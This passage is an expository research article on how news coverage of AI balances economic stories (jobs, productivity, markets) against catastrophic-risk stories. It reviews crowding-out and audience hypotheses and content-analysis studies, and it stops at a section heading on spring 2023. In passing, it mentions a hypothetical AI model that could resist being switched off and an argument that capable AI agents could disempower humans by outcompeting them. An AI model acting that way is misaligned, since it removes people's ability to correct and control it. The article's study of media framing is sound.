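# Job-loss and economic stories versus catastrophic-risk stories in news coverage of AI

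## The economic frame, the catastrophic frame and how one could affect the other

Most newspaper readers encounter artificial intelligence (AI) as an economic subject, through stories about the jobs it may take, the growth it may bring and the money investors have put into it. Less of the coverage is about catastrophe, the possibility that AI could cause mass death, escape human control or cause human extinction. Researchers who worry about the worst of these outcomes use the term existential risk, which means a risk of extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

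Since 2023, when extinction warnings from AI researchers and company heads became international news, people have disagreed about how economic and catastrophic-risk stories affect each other. Some fear that talk of jobs and share prices distracts people from the larger danger. Others think that concern about jobs will lead most people to take that danger seriously. Similar views appear in older research on elections, wars and climate change, which gives some idea of what to expect.

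### One event, four stories

In communication research, a frame is the angle from which a text treats its subject. Entman (1993) writes in *Framing* that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. By choosing what to stress, a writer can define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though a single text need not do all four. In Entman's example, American reporters covering foreign affairs during the cold war picked out civil wars abroad as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned their aggression and commended US support for the other side.

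Now suppose that a company releases an AI model able to do a month of an accountant's routine work without supervision. Four reporters at the same press conference could open their stories like this:

- Job displacement: "Accountancy firms that took on 400 graduates last autumn expect to hire 60 this year, now that software can do a trainee's work."
- Productivity: "A corner shop could soon close its books in an afternoon, and economists want to know when such savings will show up in national output."
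- Market: "Investors added $90 billion to the developer's value on Tuesday and sold shares in the firms that make accounting software."
- Catastrophic risk: "The developer's own engineers cannot fully explain how the model makes its decisions, and some researchers fear that a successor could resist being switched off."

All four reporters can have their facts right and still lead readers towards different responses. The story about graduates leads towards retraining or income support, the one about the corner shop towards faster adoption, the one about investors towards a decision to buy or sell, and the one about the engineers towards tests, limits or a halt. The job-displacement, productivity and market frames together make up the economic frame.

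The facts a writer omits matter as much as the ones included. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe option was described as "200 people will be saved", 72 percent chose it. When the same option was described as "400 people will die", 22 percent did. But Entman also warns against inferring a text's effects from its content alone, because readers bring their own beliefs and may miss an idea the text stresses or remember one it mentions in passing. Counting news stories is therefore not enough to show what the public fears.

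### What each economic frame assumes about AI

Economic stories about AI differ in their assumptions, and contrasting them as a single group with catastrophic coverage hides those differences.

Job-displacement stories presuppose that AI can do work that until recently only trained people could do, such as accounting, law or programming. Catastrophic-risk stories start from the same premise and add others, for instance that people will fail to control such systems or will use them to do great harm. A reader who accepts the job story has therefore already accepted part of the catastrophe story.

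Stories about an AI bubble often assume that investors have paid for abilities the technology does not have and may never have. A reader who believes this has a reason to discount the risk of extinction as well. But shares in AI companies can be overpriced even if AI works very well, as happens when too many firms chase the same customers. A company's share price can even fall because investors expect AI to be capable enough to take over its work.

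Stories about soaring output imply that AI works, while stories about missing productivity gains seem to imply that it doesn't. Economists caution against the second inference, citing the "productivity paradox". Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) explain in *Method, Mind, and Morality* that general-purpose technologies such as the computer took a long time to raise productivity. Disappointing figures are thus compatible with a powerful technology that firms have not yet learned to use.

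Different economic stories will probably have different effects on how seriously readers take catastrophic risk. A month of layoff stories and a month of stories about an AI bubble may add up to similar amounts of economic coverage but leave readers with opposite ideas of what AI can do.

### Limited room in the news

The crowding-out hypothesis is that attention to one frame lowers attention to, or concern about, another. Zhu (1992) stated it most clearly for news in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, describing a zero-sum game in which one issue rises at the expense of others. The paper belongs to agenda-setting research, the study of how the prominence of issues in the news affects their importance to the public.

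His argument starts from the limits on how many issues the news, the public and politicians can handle at once. An American network newscast had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of *The New York Times* held about eight. Cable channels and newsletters had already increased the volume of news, but not the time people had for it or the amount they could keep in mind. Survey respondents who could list as many important issues as they liked named no more than four or five on average. Politicians, too, often prefer to deal with one problem at a time.

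Zhu turned this into a model of how public concern changes from one week to the next:

$$\Delta P_t = b\sum_i (M_{t-1} \times Q_{i,t-1}) - c\sum_i (N_{i,t-1} \times P_{t-1})$$

Here $P$ is the share of people who name a given issue as the country's most important problem, $M$ is the amount of news about it, $Q_i$ is the share who name a competing issue $i$, and $N_i$ is the amount of news about issue $i$. The first sum represents recruitment, in which coverage of an issue wins over people who were worried about something else. The second represents defection, in which coverage of other issues draws people away. The constants $b$ and $c$ measure the strength of each effect.

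Zhu tested the model on 48 weeks of 1990 and 1991, using front-page stories from *The New York Times*, the evening news of three networks and 16 national polls. The three issues were the federal budget deficit, the Gulf war and the recession. As the theory predicts, the deficit and the war each drew concerned people away from the other. But contrary to the theory, news about either one raised concern about the recession. He attributes this to reporters, who often speculated about damage to the economy when covering the deficit or the war.

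That exception is relevant to AI because, where journalists connect two issues, coverage of one can raise concern about the other. In Zhu's data, however, this effect ran towards the economic issue. Recession news did not make people worry more about war or the deficit; if anything it drew attention away from them, though neither effect was statistically significant. His evidence is also narrow, since the three issues made up only about 40 percent of the public's answers and the polls tracked the population as a whole, not the same individuals over time. Three decades later, Zhu and Winson Peng examined some 60 years of the American public agenda. Competition between issues prevailed over both cooperation and coexistence, according to CCR's *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022), a notice from the research centre that Zhu directs in Hong Kong.

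Crowding out can also reinforce itself. Entman writes that before the Gulf War, American news offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war soon, or sanctions first and war later. Negotiation got little publicity, so it won few supporters. Politicians therefore felt no pressure to consider it, which gave reporters no reason to cover it. Someone who worries that catastrophic risk will be crowded out of public debate could describe a similar cycle.

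### Does worry run out?

A second source of the crowding-out hypothesis is psychological. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, described a "finite pool of worry", meaning that as people worry more about one risk, they worry less about others. Her main illustration is an experiment in which Argentine farmers rated their worries from 0 to 10 before and after receiving a forecast of bad growing weather. Their worry about the climate rose and their worry about politics fell, although nothing in Argentine politics had changed.

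Covid-19 let researchers test whether a new threat reduces worry about climate change, as it should if worry is finite. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) put the same questions to 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before, and on the fourth their concern fell only slightly. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent chose Covid. Yet the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" had fallen by more than half.

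*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found the same split in the United States, Italy and China, where attention to climate change fell as Covid took over but worry did not. The paper, which Weber co-authored, concluded that attention may well be finite but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. An early version, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), drew on 82,000 news articles. In a pattern that recalls Zhu's recession, more news attention to Covid went with less attention to climate change and terrorism, but with more to the economy and unemployment, which the pandemic plainly affected.

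However, Beiser-McGrath (2022), in *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern*, used a larger British panel and found that people did move the environment down their list of priorities. On a scale from 0 (put the economy first) to 10 (put the environment first), the average answer fell by about a quarter of a point, and the share naming climate or the environment as the most important issue fell by roughly one percentage point. Part of the disagreement comes from the question about the most important issue. It allows only one answer, so people can be as worried as ever about the climate and still name something else. But the shift towards the economy on the 0 to 10 scale was strong among people newly afraid of being unable to meet their living costs, and job-displacement stories can also make people fear for their livelihoods.

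Evidence from social media also adds a little support for the older theory. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) finds, across nearly 24 million posts, less fear and anxiety in climate tweets when Covid surged. The effect was strongest in 2020 and faded over the next two years. In their review, *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) show that the wider literature remains split. They contrast Weber's idea with the rival idea that living through one crisis makes people more alert to others.

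It is unclear how far these findings apply to AI. Covid and climate change are separate threats, while job loss and loss of control are two possible effects of one technology, so worry should spread more easily from one to the other. But Evensen and colleagues suspect that climate concern held up because it had become a "permanent member" of people's worries after years of familiarity. Worry about extinction by AI is much newer and may be easier to dislodge.

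Politics may have less room than the mind for both concerns. Weber describes a "single action bias" in farmers worried about global warming, who tended to make one change, to their crops, their pricing or their lobbying, and then stop, as though that had taken care of the danger. Whether legislators do the same is an open question, but they could pass a retraining bill and consider AI dealt with. Transformer's spring 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports a related fear from Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy. He argues that if campaigners against existential risk take up every popular grievance about AI, the popular items will get into legislation and existential risk will drop out.

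### Jobs as a way in

The audience hypothesis is that economic stories make people more willing to hear about catastrophic risk. Its supporters rely on three mechanisms, and each could work without the others.

The first link between the two frames is a shared premise. Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, argues that both dangers come from AI agents that are more capable than people and want different things. Such agents could take control without killing anyone, by outcompeting humans as workers, investors, political strategists and persuaders until people could no longer steer events. Unemployment would then be the most visible part of a general loss of power, since it is hard to believe that people could be unemployable yet still compete in politics. Grace allows that an AI that truly cared about people could leave them jobless but safe, and that a hostile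 one could exterminate them while they still had jobs. *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, by jesswhittles, also treats job loss as a possible and neglected route to human disempowerment.

Even if this argument about how the risks are connected is right, readers won't necessarily make the connection. Someone can accept that AI will replace accountants without going on to think about catastrophic risk, particularly if the article doesn't mention it.

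The second mechanism is that a concrete worry could come first and lead people to worry about catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and colleagues, in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), contend that direct talk of existential risk will not build the public movement they think AI policy needs. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* builds on their case with survey figures from the Seismic Foundation. Across five countries, concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, even as campaigners talked more about existential danger. The fall is evidence against the idea that repetition alone persuades people, but it doesn't show that a gentler opening would have done better. The same essay points to disputes over data centres, which have drawn crowds so large that town meetings had to move outdoors. By comparison, Transformer puts turnout at a San Francisco march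 against the AI race in March 2026 at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. The crowds at the town meetings show that data centres make people angry, but not that this anger leads people to worry about uncontrolled AI, as the audience hypothesis requires.

Campaigners plan to connect catastrophic risk to concerns people already have, a technique sociologists call bridging. Anthis and colleagues cite the American recycling industry, which struggled for years against the label "resource recovery" because it grouped recycling with burning rubbish. The industry promoted the phrase "resource recovery and recycling" instead, made its own advantages visible and grew rapidly. John Sherman, who runs a group that publicises AI risk, told Transformer that existential risk is his main concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination".

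Distrust of AI companies is the third mechanism. A worker who blames a company for cutting jobs without anyone's consent may be quicker to believe that the same company would risk everyone's life. *We are fighting a shared battle* makes a similar political argument, that the same few firms are behind whichever harm people worry about. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First calls jobs, surveillance and data centres the "symptoms" and unaccountable corporate power the disease. But distrust can also weaken warnings of catastrophe. Some of the best-known warnings have come from the heads of AI companies, and people who disbelieve those companies about everything else may take them for advertising.

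### Telling the hypotheses apart

The two hypotheses make different predictions about what journalists print, what the public fears and what politicians do.

| Level | If economic stories crowd out catastrophic risk | If economic stories build an audience for it |
|---|---|---|
| News coverage | When economic stories surge, outlets run fewer catastrophic-risk stories or give them less prominence | Catastrophic-risk stories follow the economic surge, or reporters bring both subjects into the same article |
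| Public concern | People who hear more about jobs or markets worry less about catastrophe, or rank it lower | People who begin by worrying about jobs become more worried about catastrophe, or more willing to listen |
| Political action | Politicians take up jobs and leave catastrophic risk out of their bills | Politicians who start with jobs go on to propose measures against catastrophe |

Results can differ from row to row. During Covid, climate change lost attention, but most surveys found no drop in worry about it. Similarly, stories about AI causing extinction could become less common without any drop in the number of people who are frightened. Both hypotheses could also be wrong. Evensen and colleagues found that having heard about climate protests, floods or wildfires made no measurable difference to how people's views of climate change shifted, so news may sometimes have very little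 effect.

Stories about catastrophic risk can also crowd out economic ones. Critics have long complained that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI is said to cause already, such as bias, misinformation and job loss. Transformer quotes the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, which wrote in 2025 that AI safety debates often favour "abstract future scenarios" over harms to marginalised communities. Researchers in Zurich have tested whether talk of extinction distracts readers from present harms.

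Changes in each frame's share of coverage can make it look as if job stories are crowding out extinction stories when they are not. Researchers who use content analysis, in which people or software systematically sort texts into categories, often report each frame's share of all AI stories, and those shares must add up to 100 percent. If job stories double while the number of extinction stories stays the same, extinction's share falls. The opposite error is to conclude that one kind of story increased the other because both rose together, when a striking new model may have prompted both. Raw counts help with the first problem. Addressing the second requires knowing which kind of story rose first, and whether the reporters, readers or politicians who took up catastrophic risk did so because of an earlier interest in jobs.

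## How often each frame appears in the news

Researchers who count AI news stories find more about the economy than about catastrophe. The ratio varies by study and year, from a little under two to one to more than six to one, and at some publications catastrophe stories are more common. Much of this variation comes from which outlets researchers search, which words or categories they use to identify each frame, and whether they include all AI stories or only those that mention harm.

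Two studies give enough detail for a reader to redo the arithmetic. One covers American news from 2012 to 2020, and the other covers 27 countries from January 2022 to October 2024.

### American news from 2012 to 2020

The older count comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, searched 7.9 million English-language articles from 325 American sources in the LexisNexis news archive. They found 125,567 articles that mentioned AI, and then used keywords to look for four frames:

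- World Without Work, in which AI replaces human labour. The search terms included "mass joblessness", "livelihoods" and "jobs eliminated", as well as "replace" or "displace" close to the word "job".
- Economic Gold Rush, in which AI raises productivity and creates great wealth. Here the terms included "AI revolution" and "golden opportunity".
- Killer Robots, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human supervision. An article counted if it mentioned AI along with a term such as "autonomous weapons", "slaughterbots" or "laws of war".
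- Competition, in which countries or companies race each other. The terms included "arms race", "Sputnik" and "rivalry", within 20 characters of a mention of AI.

World Without Work corresponds to the job-displacement frame and Economic Gold Rush to the productivity frame. Over the nine years, the search found 688 occurrences of World Without Work, 670 of Economic Gold Rush and 480 of Killer Robots. The two economic frames together therefore outnumbered Killer Robots by 1,358 to 480, or 2.8 to 1. In 2020 alone, they outnumbered it by 6.6 to 1, with 301 occurrences of World Without Work, 337 of Economic Gold Rush and 96 of Killer Robots. Competition was more common than any of the others, with 1,702 occurrences, but it fits neither side of the comparison because it mixes military and business rivalry.

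The year 2020 has a large effect on the total. Without it, there are 720 economic occurrences and 384 Killer Robots occurrences for 2012 to 2019, a ratio of 1.9 to 1. Economic occurrences in 2020 nearly equalled those of the previous eight years combined. There were 96 Killer Robots occurrences in 2020, twice the yearly average of 48 for 2012 to 2019. But the frame's share of AI articles had been falling since 2015 and was 0.2 percent in 2020, because the total number of AI articles had grown much faster. The raw counts also need some caution, because the archive's collection of outlets changed over time, with some appearing only in 2020, and Imbrie and colleagues did not adjust for that.

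As shares of AI coverage, World Without Work (fear of job loss) and Killer Robots (fear of autonomous weapons) both peaked in 2015, perhaps because of general excitement about AI that year. That timing doesn't look much like one frame crowding out the other either. The optimistic Gold Rush frame peaked in 2018.

A more basic problem is that Killer Robots is a poor stand-in for the catastrophic-risk frame. Its search terms include "existential risk" and "threat to humanity", but most come from arms control, such as the United Nations convention on conventional weapons, a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons and the Martens Clause, a principle in the laws of war. An article about diplomats discussing a weapons treaty would count, but one about an AI system escaping its developers' control would count only if it used one of the listed terms. The 2.8 to 1 figure therefore compares economic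 stories mainly with stories about autonomous weapons.

The ratio also describes only a small part of the news, since just 3,207 articles, or 2.6 percent of those that mentioned AI, used any of the four frames. The other 97 percent included much plain financial reporting, along with product advertisements and passing mentions of AI. A wider definition of the market frame would include many of those financial reports, so the ratio leaves out a large part of what could be called economic coverage.

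To check what their keywords had missed, Imbrie and colleagues read 250 articles and found six that arguably did use one of the frames. They took this as reassuring, but the same rate, 2.4 percent, across the roughly 122,000 articles in which the search found no frame would be about 2,900 articles, almost as many as the search had found. The estimate is rough because it rests on six articles, but it suggests that the keywords may have caught only about half of the stories they were meant to catch. Nobody knows whether the missed stories were more about jobs or more about weapons.

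### The same search at different outlets

The choice of outlets affects the result even more than the choice of year. CSET's published counts for individual outlets show how far the same search terms can diverge:

| Outlet | Economic occurrences (jobs + gold rush) | Killer Robots occurrences | Economic per Killer Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slate | 5 (3 + 2) | 16 | 0.3 |
| Wired | 7 (4 + 3) | 15 | 0.5 |
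| The New York Times | 86 (79 + 7) | 121 | 0.7 |
| CNN | 75 (58 + 17) | 55 | 1.4 |
| Forbes | 177 (81 + 96) | 43 | 4.1 |
| PR Newswire | 264 (56 + 208) | 27 | 9.8 |
| Seeking Alpha | 187 (107 + 80) | 2 | 93.5 |

Killer robots were more common than both economic frames together at *The New York Times*, but they hardly appeared at Seeking Alpha, a website for investors. A sample of only general newspapers and magazines could have suggested that American journalists wrote more about robot weapons than about the economy when covering AI. In the financial press alone, the economic frames were more than 90 times as common as killer robots.

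When the *Times* framed AI in economic terms, it nearly always wrote about lost jobs, while *Forbes* and PR Newswire carried more about new wealth.

PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire distribute announcements that companies write and pay for. These three services supplied 43 percent of the AI articles in the sample and 301 of the 670 Gold Rush occurrences. Leaving them out lowers the overall ratio from 2.8 to 2.2. But the archive did not include *The Wall Street Journal*, a business newspaper that would probably have raised the ratio, or *The Washington Post*.

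### Reported harms in 27 countries

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the best source for a measure closer to catastrophic risk. It has a separate category for existential risk, defined as the possible extinction of humanity or collapse of civilisation because of AI.

The researchers searched GDELT, a database that logs online news from around the world, for 41 terms such as "chatbot", "facial recognition" and "driverless car". This produced 1.2 million English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They kept only articles from national news outlets with a rating for political leaning, which left 163,314. They were able to download the text of 42,853 of these, about a quarter. Most of the others were behind paywalls or had disappeared. American outlets supplied 43 percent of the final sample, and India and the United Kingdom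 together supplied another 23 percent.

No team could easily read that many articles, so the researchers used GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. The work had three steps:

1. The model read each article and decided whether it described any effect of AI on people or society, good or bad. It found one in 32,439 articles.
2. It wrote a one-sentence summary of every negative effect in those articles. This gave 47,731 summaries, which came from 16,312 articles.
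3. It assigned each summary to one of 32 categories. "Economic" covered harm to jobs, financial systems and trading, and "existential" covered extinction and collapse.

An article with several harms could fall into several categories. Economic risks appeared in about 25.3 percent of the 16,312 articles and existential risks in 7.24 percent, which makes 3.5 to 1. These percentages describe only the articles that reported some harm. Over all 42,853 AI articles, the shares are much smaller:

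| What the percentage is a share of | Economic | Existential | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,312 articles that report a harm | 25.3% | 7.24% | 3.5 to 1 |
| All 42,853 AI articles | 9.6% | 2.8% | 3.5 to 1 |
| 1,060 summaries of harms, labelled by hand | 13.2% | 3.6% | 3.7 to 1 |

Of every 100 AI articles from these outlets, about ten mentioned an economic harm, about three mentioned a threat to humanity's survival, and most mentioned neither. The ratio is the same in the first two rows because only the total changes, but the second row better shows how rarely a regular reader would have come across the subject.

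### How well the language model did

The third row of the table comes from a test of the model's accuracy. Two of the researchers independently labelled 1,060 of the summaries, with an agreement score of 0.97, where 1 is complete agreement. They then compared the model's labels with their own.

Precision is the share of the model's labels in a category that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases in that category that the model found. The F1 score combines the two and runs from 0 to 1. The model's average F1 score across all categories was 0.60, which Allaham and colleagues call suboptimal. They dropped about half of their broad categories from the analysis and kept the six in which recall was at least 0.7.

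Existential risk was one of the easier categories for the model to identify. It found 36 of the 38 summaries that the researchers had labelled existential (recall 0.95), but also applied the label to about a dozen that they had put in other categories (precision 0.75). Economic risk has no published score of its own, so the error rate of the economic count in the ratio is unknown. It belongs to a broad group called societal risks, along with deception and election interference, for which precision was 0.69 and recall 0.82.

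The model also overreported harm. The researchers judged that 97 of the 1,060 summaries described no real harm, but the model labelled only about 5 percent of these correctly. It gave most of the others a harm label, which probably inflates several categories.

The prompt printed in the paper's appendix also appears to contain a copying error. It defines existential threats as inequalities in access to AI, which is the definition of another category, ethical risks. If the model received the same text, it must have relied on the category's name, and the high recall suggests that this worked well enough.

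Given these problems, the hand-labelled sample is the best reason to trust the result. The two researchers found 140 economic harms and 38 existential ones, a ratio of 3.7 to 1, which is close to the model's figure. But the sample counts individual harms instead of articles, and the researchers labelled only the model's summaries, so they could not catch harms that the summaries left out.

### What a count of harms leaves out

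The focus on harm affects the result more than any labelling error does. When the researchers narrowed the sample from 42,853 articles to 16,312, they removed every article in which the model detected no negative effect of AI. About 16,000 of the removed articles described an effect that was not negative.

Productivity and market stories are especially likely to be excluded at this step. An article about software that saves accountants ten hours a week reports no harm, and neither does one about record profits at a chipmaker. A report on a falling share price might be kept if it blamed AI for instability in the markets, but a report on a rising one would not. The ratio of 3.5 to 1 therefore mostly compares job loss with extinction. The whole economic frame must be larger than job loss alone, though nobody has measured by how much in this sample. Paywalls probably lower the economic count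 further, since many financial newspapers charge for access.

The count of catastrophic-risk stories also misses some articles. Mass death short of extinction does not fit the existential category, so an article about AI helping terrorists build a biological weapon would go under violence and extremism. That category belongs to a group called content safety, which also covers child abuse material, hate speech and sexual deepfakes, and which appeared in 8.29 percent of the articles that reported harm. Even if all of those articles had been about weapons of mass destruction, and none had also mentioned extinction, the existential category and content safety together would make up 15.5 percent, well below the 25.3 percent for economic risks. Some stories about military AI may be in other categories, but counting them is unlikely to change the order.

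The regional figures provide a rough test of whether articles about societal harms, a group that includes job loss, crowd out articles about extinction. If they do, regions with a higher share of one should have a lower share of the other. African outlets fit this pattern, with the highest share for societal risks (55.6 percent) and the lowest for existential risks. Middle Eastern outlets also fit it, with the lowest share for societal risks (43.0 percent) and one of the two highest for existential risks (9.0 percent). But European outlets had the same 9.0 percent share for existential risks and an above-average share for societal risks. Six regions are too few to settle the question, and most of the Middle Eastern articles came from Israel.

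Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1 percent of their harm stories compared with 6.8 percent. In Australia and New Zealand, the figure for right-leaning outlets was 23.1 percent, but the sample contained very few articles from those outlets.

### How wider categories change the ratio

The same team's second study shows how much the result depends on what counts as an economic or a catastrophic story. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) uses the same database and months but covers only the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It instead sorts harms with categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks into seven domains.

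Of 12,385 articles that reported a harm, 4,477 (36 percent) mentioned "socioeconomic and environmental" harms and 2,366 (19 percent) mentioned "AI system safety, failures and limitations". This ratio of 1.9 to 1 is little more than half the ratio in the 27-country study. Because the two samples overlap heavily, the difference can't be due to a sudden change in journalists' interests and more likely comes from the studies' different categories.

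Both of the new categories are wider than the old ones, but the safety category grew more. It includes AI systems that pursue their own goals against human wishes and systems with dangerous capabilities, both of which are central to the catastrophic-risk frame. It also includes systems that are unreliable or hard to interpret, so a story about a chatbot that gives bad advice can be in the same category as a story about human extinction. The economic category includes job loss, inequality, the electricity use of data centres and weak regulation. It also includes competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems, which many people who worry about catastrophe regard as one of its main causes.

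The model's labels matched human ones much better in this study, with an average F1 score of 0.90 on a test of 300 summaries, perhaps because the broad categories were easier to apply. Even when applied accurately, these categories are less useful for comparing job stories with extinction stories.

Allaham and colleagues also give examples of very different stories that fall into the same category. In right-leaning American outlets, safety stories centred on AI that might cause mass harm, wipe out humankind or escape human control. Left-leaning outlets wrote more about systems that don't work well, such as a chatbot with crude safeguards that users can easily break. A count of AI safety stories includes both kinds, although only the first presents AI as a possible catastrophe.

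The ratio also varied by country. It was lowest in Israel, at about 1.2 to 1, and highest in Australia and South Africa, at 2.4 to 1. In the United States it was 1.9 to 1. The Israeli and South African figures are each based on fewer than 300 articles.

### Studies that do not measure existential risk

Other recent research confirms that economic subjects are prominent in AI news, but most of it has no separate count of existential risk, so it provides little evidence of how coverage of the two compares.

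*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025), a Swiss-led study, comes closest to comparing the two kinds of story, though it does not do so directly. It draws on 2,594 articles published between November 2020 and November 2022 in eight newspapers from Switzerland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Eleven trained coders read the articles and found a storyline about AI in 1,588. The most common frame was progress, which made up 35.5 percent of all frames recorded and covers AI's usefulness in daily life as well as concrete dangers such as misuse. Economic consequences made up 13.1 percent.

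Their scheme includes extinction only as one side of a frame called "boon and bane". The other side is euphoria, the view of AI as a cure for everything or the start of a new age. There is some reason to group them, since both treat AI as a force that will transform human life, but the frame's share therefore doesn't measure how often catastrophic risk appears.

The Swiss study also suggests that automated methods can badly misjudge whether economic stories express hopes of growth or fears of job loss. The researchers analysed the same articles with software that groups words into topics and estimates how positive or negative they are. The software put economic consequences at 16.7 percent, not far from the human figure, but it found mostly negative economic stories where the human coders had found mostly positive ones. Zai and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the software's limited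 ability to account for context.

The newspapers they chose include *The Wall Street Journal*, which partly fills a gap in CSET's data. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) also helps fill it, with 208 articles published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and the *Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. The researchers recorded the costs and benefits that each article attributed to AI, and whether its language expressed hype or disappointment. The articles were mostly cautious in tone and covered everyday uses and current effects more than distant futures. This suggests that extinction was a minor theme in these papers at the time, but the researchers were studying hype and disappointment, not the balance between job loss and extinction. Nearly half of the articles came from the *Journal*, so a business paper strongly influences the totals.

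*Covering AI in Danish business* (Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg, 2026) has more recent data but a narrower subject. It covers 498 articles from 2025 about AI in Danish companies. The researchers rated 47 percent of the articles positive and 21 percent negative, and placed a third in a category called "strategy and positioning". Because they included only articles that linked AI to a Danish company, economic subjects were bound to dominate. The results show what kind of business stories Danish journalists write about AI, but they can't be used to compare how often economic and catastrophic-risk stories appear.

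In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to extract a moral, or lesson, from each of 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They grouped many of these morals under "caution", which covers risk, ethics, regulation and harm, or "innovation", which covers progress, efficiency and growth. North American articles leaned more towards caution than those from the other regions.

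This division doesn't match the one between economic and catastrophic stories. Reports on layoffs and on extinction could both carry a cautionary moral, while a report on rising output would carry a moral of innovation. The study also helps show whether North American journalists are unusually worried about AI. Piper and Pearman compared the AI articles with other articles from the same outlets and found that North American news is more negative in general. They estimated that 33 percent of its AI articles were negative, compared with 41 percent of its other articles. After they adjusted for tone, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15 percentage points to five. Gloomy North American stories about AI may therefore reflect the general negativity of the region's news more than any special fear of the technology.

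Anthis and colleagues mapped the topics in newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 to learn how people make sense of AI, rather than to compare how often job loss and extinction appear. They also cite an analysis of 30 years of *The New York Times* by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, which found that concern about losing control of AI and hope for its uses in healthcare were both growing before the recent surge of interest.

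None of these counts reaches September 2026, when extinction warnings led the news. The Danish articles are the latest and end in December 2025, and no study reports a share for existential risk after October 2024. The ratio could have changed a good deal since then, and even the 27-country study would need updating before anyone used it to describe current coverage.

### Why economic stories keep coming back

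The gap probably exists partly because economic news arrives on a schedule. Reporters generally need a news peg, an event that makes a subject worth covering now. Listed companies in the United States report their earnings every quarter, and the government publishes employment figures every month. Ten large technology companies and one monthly jobs report give an editor 52 scheduled occasions a year to ask what AI is doing to profits or work. Layoffs provide more pegs at irregular intervals, each with a company, a number of job cuts and people to interview.

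Stories about catastrophes that have not happened have no such timetable. Someone has to give reporters an occasion to write them, for example by publishing a warning, resigning from a company or releasing a film. CSET's data contain two likely examples. Killer Robots stories peaked in 2015, while the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants to ban autonomous weapons, was heavily publicizing its cause. A smaller rise in 2017 may reflect *Slaughterbots*, a short film about lethal drones that spread widely online after it was shown at a United Nations meeting. When such efforts stop, reporters lose their reason to return to the subject, whether or not the danger has changed.

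Companies also work to produce economic news. They send out announcements when they launch a product, adopt a tool or raise money, which helps explain why press-release services supplied so much of CSET's sample. They also offer people to quote. In the Swiss study, journalists voiced most of the frames, followed by business figures (13.4 percent) and scientists (11.5 percent), while interest groups had only a marginal share. Business figures also tended to appear alongside the economic frame. Vicsek and colleagues found that articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers.

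The Danish study by Vestergaard and colleagues found few stories about companies that make little or no use of AI, which is a small parallel to the problem of covering catastrophe. Companies can announce that they are adopting AI, but they usually say nothing when they decide against it, even though either decision might interest readers.

This explanation is plausible, but none of the studies tests it directly. Zai and colleagues come closest when they describe the public debate about AI as event-driven, but they mean that coverage depends on unplanned events because the debate has no institutional driver such as an election or a parliamentary debate. Earnings reports and jobs figures, by contrast, are scheduled well in advance. Researchers could check how much these releases matter by recording the event that prompted each article, or by comparing the number of economic AI stories in weeks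 with and without major earnings reports.

If the calendar matters, economic stories should appear fairly steadily and catastrophic-risk stories in bursts. An average over nearly three years, such as the 7.24 percent in the 27-country study, would hide those bursts. The same figure could result from occasional mentions all year round or from a few weeks of heavy coverage followed by almost none.

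## Spring 2023: extinction warnings and job forecasts in the same months

One such burst came in the spring of 2023. OpenAI had launched its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and on 14 March it released a stronger model, GPT-4. Over the next eleven weeks, reporters had a run of news pegs for both kinds of story:

- 26 March: economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation.
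- 28 March: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about dangers from powerful technologies, released an open letter asking for a pause in training the most capable systems.
- 29 March: *Time* ran an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted AI development shut down.
- Early May: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks.
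- 30 May: the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction.

### A pause letter that asked about jobs

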